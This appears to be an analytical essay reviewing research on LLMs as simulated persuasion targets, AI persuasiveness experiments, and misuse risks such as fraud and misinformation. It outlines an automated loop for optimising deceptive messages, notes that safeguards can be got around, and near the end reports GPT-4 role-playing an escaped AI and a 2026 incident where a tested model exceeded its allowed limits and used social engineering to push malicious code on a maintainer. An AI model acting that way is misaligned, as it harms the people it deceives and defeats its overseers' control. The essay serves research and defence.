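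Nobody can now repeat the experiments on the original model, because OpenAI withdrew it in January 2024, as it had announced in *GPT-4 API general availability*. This is a practical weakness of the comparison with mice, since a company can retire a model within little more than a year, while laboratories can keep breeding the same strain of mice for decades.

### Nationality and language

The 2023 simulation barely reproduced the differences between countries. It also used only English, while the real participants read the article in their own languages. Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024) looked into this in *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, using a newer model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They simulated all 7,286 participants, this time using the real combinations of traits instead of drawing each trait separately.

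The researchers fitted the same equations to the human and simulated answers and measured how often the coefficients had the same sign, allowing for uncertainty. Guessing would give about 50%. When the prompt left out the participant's country, the signs for differences between countries agreed 51% of the time. Naming the country raised this to 70%. Agreement on the effects of framing and deprivation rose only from 62% to 64%.

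The researchers tested prompts in 12 languages, checked by native speakers. When every participant got the same language, GPT-3.5's country differences still matched people's better than chance, except on framing and deprivation in Greek and Hebrew. When each participant got their own country's language, as in the real study, the match was no longer significantly better than chance. The language changed GPT-3.5's answers, but not in the way that nationality changes people's.

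Matching signs is also a lenient test because it ignores the size of the effects. Swedish participants scored 0.778 below the average for persuasion, but simulated Swedes scored only 0.041 below it. GPT-3.5 underestimated most national differences but exaggerated the effect of blaming immigrants, which was −0.749 in the simulation and −0.111 in people.

In 2023 the team stressed that no significant effect ran in opposite directions in people and GPT-3. The follow-up weakens that reassurance. Blaming both groups had an extra effect on persuasion of −0.120 in people but +1.111 in GPT-3.5. The extra effect on mobilisation had opposite signs in the two models, at +0.324 for GPT-3 and −0.170 for GPT-3.5.

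The only improvement was in the deprivation effects. Griffin and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 missed these because its invented participants lacked realistic combinations of traits. With real combinations, the simulation reproduced one of the two effects almost exactly (+0.065, against +0.064 in people) but still missed the other. The model had also changed, so it is unclear whether the more realistic profiles caused the improvement.

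### Newer models and simulated participants

Simulated participants have become popular since then, especially for studying social media, partly because they cost less than people. The 2023 repetition experiment cost about $200 with GPT-3 and a few thousand dollars with people. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) review simulations that reproduced echo chambers, political clustering and other patterns seen in real networks, and cite problems including too little variety and difficulty in imitating toxic behaviour. A simulation can produce a realistic-looking network even if its members change their minds for the wrong reasons, so the researchers tested the illusory truth effect directly.

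With Griffin's approval, they used his 100 statements to test four small models. Each model played a social media user and scrolled through five feeds of four posts each, with one statement appearing in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The feeds contained no ratings, so the model had no earlier number to copy. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

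| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only GPT-5-nano showed no significant effect of repetition on truth ratings. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma comes closest to people, because its truth ratings rose more than the other models' did. That seems generous, since people's ratings in the 2023 experiment rose only for truth, whereas Gemma also rated repeated statements as considerably more important and cheerful. Llama's ratings rose only for truth, but by very little, and they fell on the other scales. None of the four models really reproduces the human pattern.

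The new experiment did not include people, and it used five exposures in a social media setting instead of one earlier rating, so some of the differences from the earlier results may come from the design. But all four models went through the same procedure and each gave a different result, so a finding from one model can't be assumed to hold for LLMs in general.

The experiment also casts doubt on the value of simulating many participants. When the researchers repeated a run with the same prompts, the ratings were practically identical, even at a setting meant to make answers more random. The other posts in the feed accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statement itself did. A thousand runs can average out the effects of different prompts, but they aren't equivalent to responses from a thousand independent people.

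Repetition can also happen during training. *CogBias* (2026) cites evidence that models can become very confident in false claims that appear often in their training text, and compares this to illusory truth in people. Griffin and colleagues considered training GPT-3 further on their statements, but thought this would be more like learning facts at school than the usual experiment. A model could therefore be unaffected by a claim repeated five times in a feed and still treat as true a claim that appeared thousands of times in its training text.

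A model that resists repetition may still be swayed by argument. Bouleimen and colleagues cite work by Geng and others (2025) in which GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion, which supplies reasons as well as repetition. This result is not directly comparable with the one for GPT-5-nano, which is a different, smaller model.

Larger models may not make better stand-ins for people. Bouleimen and colleagues point to 2025 research which found that larger models were not consistently better at writing social media posts like a human. They also suggest that safety training may suppress human-like biases in commercial models. Developers have good reason to want an assistant that doesn't treat a claim as true just because it has seen it before, but that would make the model less useful for studying how rumours spread among people.

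## What persuadable and persuasive models mean for misuse

A model that responds to rumours as people do would also be useful to anyone who wants to spread them. Griffin and colleagues ended their 2023 paper on influence with this possibility. Their argument has four steps:

1. Generative AI writes many versions of a message intended to deceive or persuade.
2. A second model plays the target, and its answers show how well each version works.
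3. The attacker keeps the best versions, refines them and tests them again.
4. No human has to read anything, so the whole process runs at "silicon speed". A chatbot might even do it during a conversation.

Advertisers and political campaigns already test their messages on people, which costs money and takes time. A fraudster who tests a scam on real people also risks being reported. A good enough model of the target would remove these limits. However, the researchers thought that studying influence with LLMs might well produce only slightly better methods, and they discussed the dangers in case it produced much better ones.

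### The researchers' dilemma

Griffin and his colleagues considered uses ranging from fraud and international propaganda to advertising and helping people quit smoking. They thought the negatives outweighed the positives. That seems to be a reason to stop the research, but if they stopped, less scrupulous people would carry on, and defenders would understand the new methods less well than attackers. They leave the dilemma open and call for more research and discussion.

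One suggested defensive use of language models is as "weather vanes", whose answers might reveal the drift of a large body of messages even when no single message looks suspicious. The researchers thought it tempting but unwise to counter manipulation with more manipulation.

They also had doubts about manipulation for good ends, even though health campaigns already use science to choose their messages and better science could seem like an extension of that. The researchers replied that some methods could compromise people's autonomy even when the goal is good. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. The process described above selects whatever changes the target's answers, so it could produce either, and the score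 wouldn't show which.

The dilemma is probably less severe for research on detecting campaigns or making models harder to mislead, which helps defenders much more than attackers. Publishing an accurate simulator of a gullible pensioner would mainly help attackers.

### Can a simulated audience pick better messages?

The argument depends on the second step, because fast testing is useless if the test is wrong. A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose that the true effects of the candidate messages follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the model's scores have a correlation of r with those effects. Choosing the top-scoring message out of n, instead of a random one, then improves the effect on average by:

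gain = r × σ × m(n)

Here m(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 messages, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million. Going from 12 messages to a million therefore only triples the gain, while doubling the accuracy of the scores (r) doubles it. Several rounds of refinement could produce a larger gain than a single round of selection, but they would also increasingly favour messages that score well because of the scoring model's mistakes.

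Simulated audiences make many such mistakes. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a review of over 100 simulation studies, which found that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about its size. That may be enough to choose between two very different messages, but picking the best of a thousand similar ones is harder. The paper also cites a test on headlines from the website Upworthy, in which a panel of ten simulated personas ranked headlines less accurately than a single prompt asking for a generic reader's view. In another study it cites, simulated customers expressed only half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy, so a fraudster who relied on customers like these would think weak messages were strong.

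*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a more elaborate simulator of a persuasion target. It splits each message into separate claims, updates probabilities representing the target's beliefs, and then writes the target's reply.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the whole process in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, a chatbot produced 12 or 20 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-source models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive, and a small one that could run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024. Models that their developers had already trained heavily gained only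 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar.

So automatic selection can work, even without a large laboratory. But the scoring model was trained on real people's reactions, which an attacker would have to collect first. A stronger test of the 2023 argument would be to select messages using only simulated people, then compare their effect on a real audience with that of ordinary messages.

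Knowing the target also helped less than one would expect from the argument. Hackenburg and his colleagues tailored conversations to people's attitudes and backgrounds in several ways. On average this added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1.

### How persuasive conversations with AI are

The 2025 experiments tested much more than this kind of selection. In total, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

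Giving people facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It was more persuasive than storytelling or appeals to moral values, and 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

This also reduced accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. But the falsehoods don't seem to add to the persuasion. One model told to make things up was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction. The errors are more likely a side effect of producing so many claims.

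*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had strong financial incentives to win. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and prepared for weeks.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
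| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers then limited the AI to short messages written at human speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with these limits, compared with about 37 without them. Griffin and his colleagues had worried about how fast machines can prepare messages, but these results suggest that speed matters at least as much during the conversation, when a person has no time to check one claim before the next arrives. Participants were also very bad at noticing errors. Whether they felt they had been lied to was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false.

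Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

Persuasive models can also argue for false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models that argued for the theory raised belief substantially, and models that argued against it lowered belief, but arguing against it was not consistently more effective. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards are encouraging, but they depend on whoever controls the model, and a criminal running an open model can leave out the instruction to be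 accurate.

Warning people that an AI is trying to persuade them may not help much. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, and telling them its purpose in advance did not detectably weaken the effect. Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI argued without facts, compared with 13.8 points when it argued briefly but could use evidence.

Education looks more promising. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one in training. Afterwards, their odds of being persuaded by an AI were 42% lower than those of a control group. If half of untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of trained people would be. But persuasion fell in every scenario, including an appeal for charity, so the training may have made people warier of AI in general as well as better at recognising bad requests.

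### From experiments to elections and fraud

People in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, but in ordinary life they can ignore it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, it secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, which moved opinion by 1 percentage point. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

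The covert effect was probably small more because the topic rarely came up than because people resisted the arguments. Even so, if a company with 10 million users could achieve a shift of one percentage point, that would be 100,000 people, which is not trivial. But the company would have to take a large legal and commercial risk for a modest effect on one issue.

The American midterm elections of 2026 also gave little sign of powerful AI persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, because many things affect an election and most advertisements aren't conversations. However, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language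 Models*, found in survey experiments that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did.

In one campaign that Tadepalli describes, only 1.7% of the voters texted by a chatbot replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 voters targeted. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns used these tools partly to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

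None of this is very reassuring about fraud. A fraudster can ignore everyone who doesn't answer and needs the victim to believe the story only until the money has gone, whereas a political campaign has to win over a large part of the electorate and keep its support until election day. A 1.7% response rate would disappoint a politician, but it would bring a fraudster 17,000 replies from a million messages.

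The most relevant experiment is therefore probably the one that measured donations. Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Still, giving pennies from a bonus to a famous charity is much easier than handing your savings to a stranger, so the experiment can't show how well an AI would defraud people.

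### The 2023 survey of illicit uses

In August 2023, five months after the influence paper, Griffin and three colleagues reviewed the wider misuse of language models in *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Kleinberg, Mozes and colleagues, 2023), which divides the subject into three parts. Threats are the harmful things that models make possible, such as phishing emails. Prevention measures are attempts to stop them, such as filters and safety training. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in those measures, which make the threats possible again. This structure is useful because it shows that a chatbot's refusal does not remove a threat if people can get around the refusal. The survey also cites a theoretical argument that any safeguard that makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it leaves a model open to attack.

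The researchers found 93 relevant papers, 43 of which had not passed peer review. Peer-reviewed work made up 75% of the papers on threats, 48% of those on prevention measures and only 20% of those on vulnerabilities. The researchers called for peer review to help identify the most pressing problems and set priorities.

Peer review would catch some weak claims. According to the survey, for example, a researcher used AI to write personalised phishing emails to 600 British members of parliament as a demonstration, but nobody measured how good the emails were. But reviewers mainly judge whether a study supports its conclusions, and a sound study can describe a crime that hardly anyone commits. Setting priorities also requires counts of victims and losses, which were scarce in 2023 and are still patchy. Review is also slow, and models change quickly.

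The survey listed six kinds of threat: fraud and impersonation, malware, scientific misconduct, misinformation, the leaking of private information from training data, and data poisoning. By 2026 there was considerable evidence of real misuse in at least the first and fourth:

- **Fraud and impersonation:** besides the scams reported to the FBI, state-linked groups have used AI to create false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. This example comes from the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary by the UK government body that tests AI models.
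- **Misinformation:** *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) analysed 112 cases, of which 58 misrepresented the actions or views of prominent politicians. Most of these used fake video or audio. The survey had concentrated on written text, so here the 2020 workshop's concern about deepfakes describes the British cases better.

Malware is harder to separate from the general growth in AI-assisted hacking. The survey mentioned two criminal tools on sale in 2023, WormGPT and FraudGPT, but their availability doesn't show that they work well or that many criminals use them.

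### Models that others can influence, and models that act

In 2023, Griffin and his colleagues also warned that if future AIs could act in the real world, people would need to make them immune to unwanted influence. This has become more urgent because many models now work as agents that read emails, run software and make purchases, and any text they read could be an attempt to mislead them.

GPT-5's changes of mind in the work by Geng and others suggest that language models are far from immune to persuasion. Researchers have also found that classic principles of persuasion make models more likely to comply with objectionable requests.

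But complete immunity to persuasion would be a bad goal. A model that never changes its answer can't learn from a user who corrects a mistake, and its developers may struggle to correct it too. A model should change its mind when there are good reasons to. A high rate of changed answers doesn't measure this by itself, because some changes may be improvements. A better test would put equal pressure on a model's right and wrong answers and measure whether it gives up the wrong ones more often.

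Griffin also explored what an AI might do if it acted against people. The 2020 article had treated general AI, which could do most of what humans can, as a distant prospect. A few years later, he and Riggs had GPT-4 play an escaped AI in a matrix game, a kind of wargame in which players take turns proposing an action and arguing why it would succeed. The other players can object, and an umpire then decides what happens, sometimes with dice. GPT-4 played through a human operator against six people who did not know about its role.

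The game is interesting as a sign of how quickly the subject came to seem worth exploring, but it is very weak evidence about real behaviour. GPT-4 was following an instruction to play an escaped AI, and its training text contains plenty of fiction about what escaped AIs do. The operator may have affected the moves, and one game can't show what usually happens. A matrix game also rewards a plausible argument for an action, whereas a real escaped AI would have to carry the action out.

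An incident in the summer of 2026 is more informative because nobody had asked the model to play a villain. According to the AI Security Institute, a model it was testing went beyond what its testers had allowed while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. One incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but this one combines two things that Griffin and his colleagues had discussed separately: AI that can act in the world and AI that manipulates people.

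Griffin's published position on these questions rests on his work up to 2024, so it predates the large experiments on persuasion. He has not publicly revised the 2023 judgement that the harms of this research seem to outweigh its benefits.
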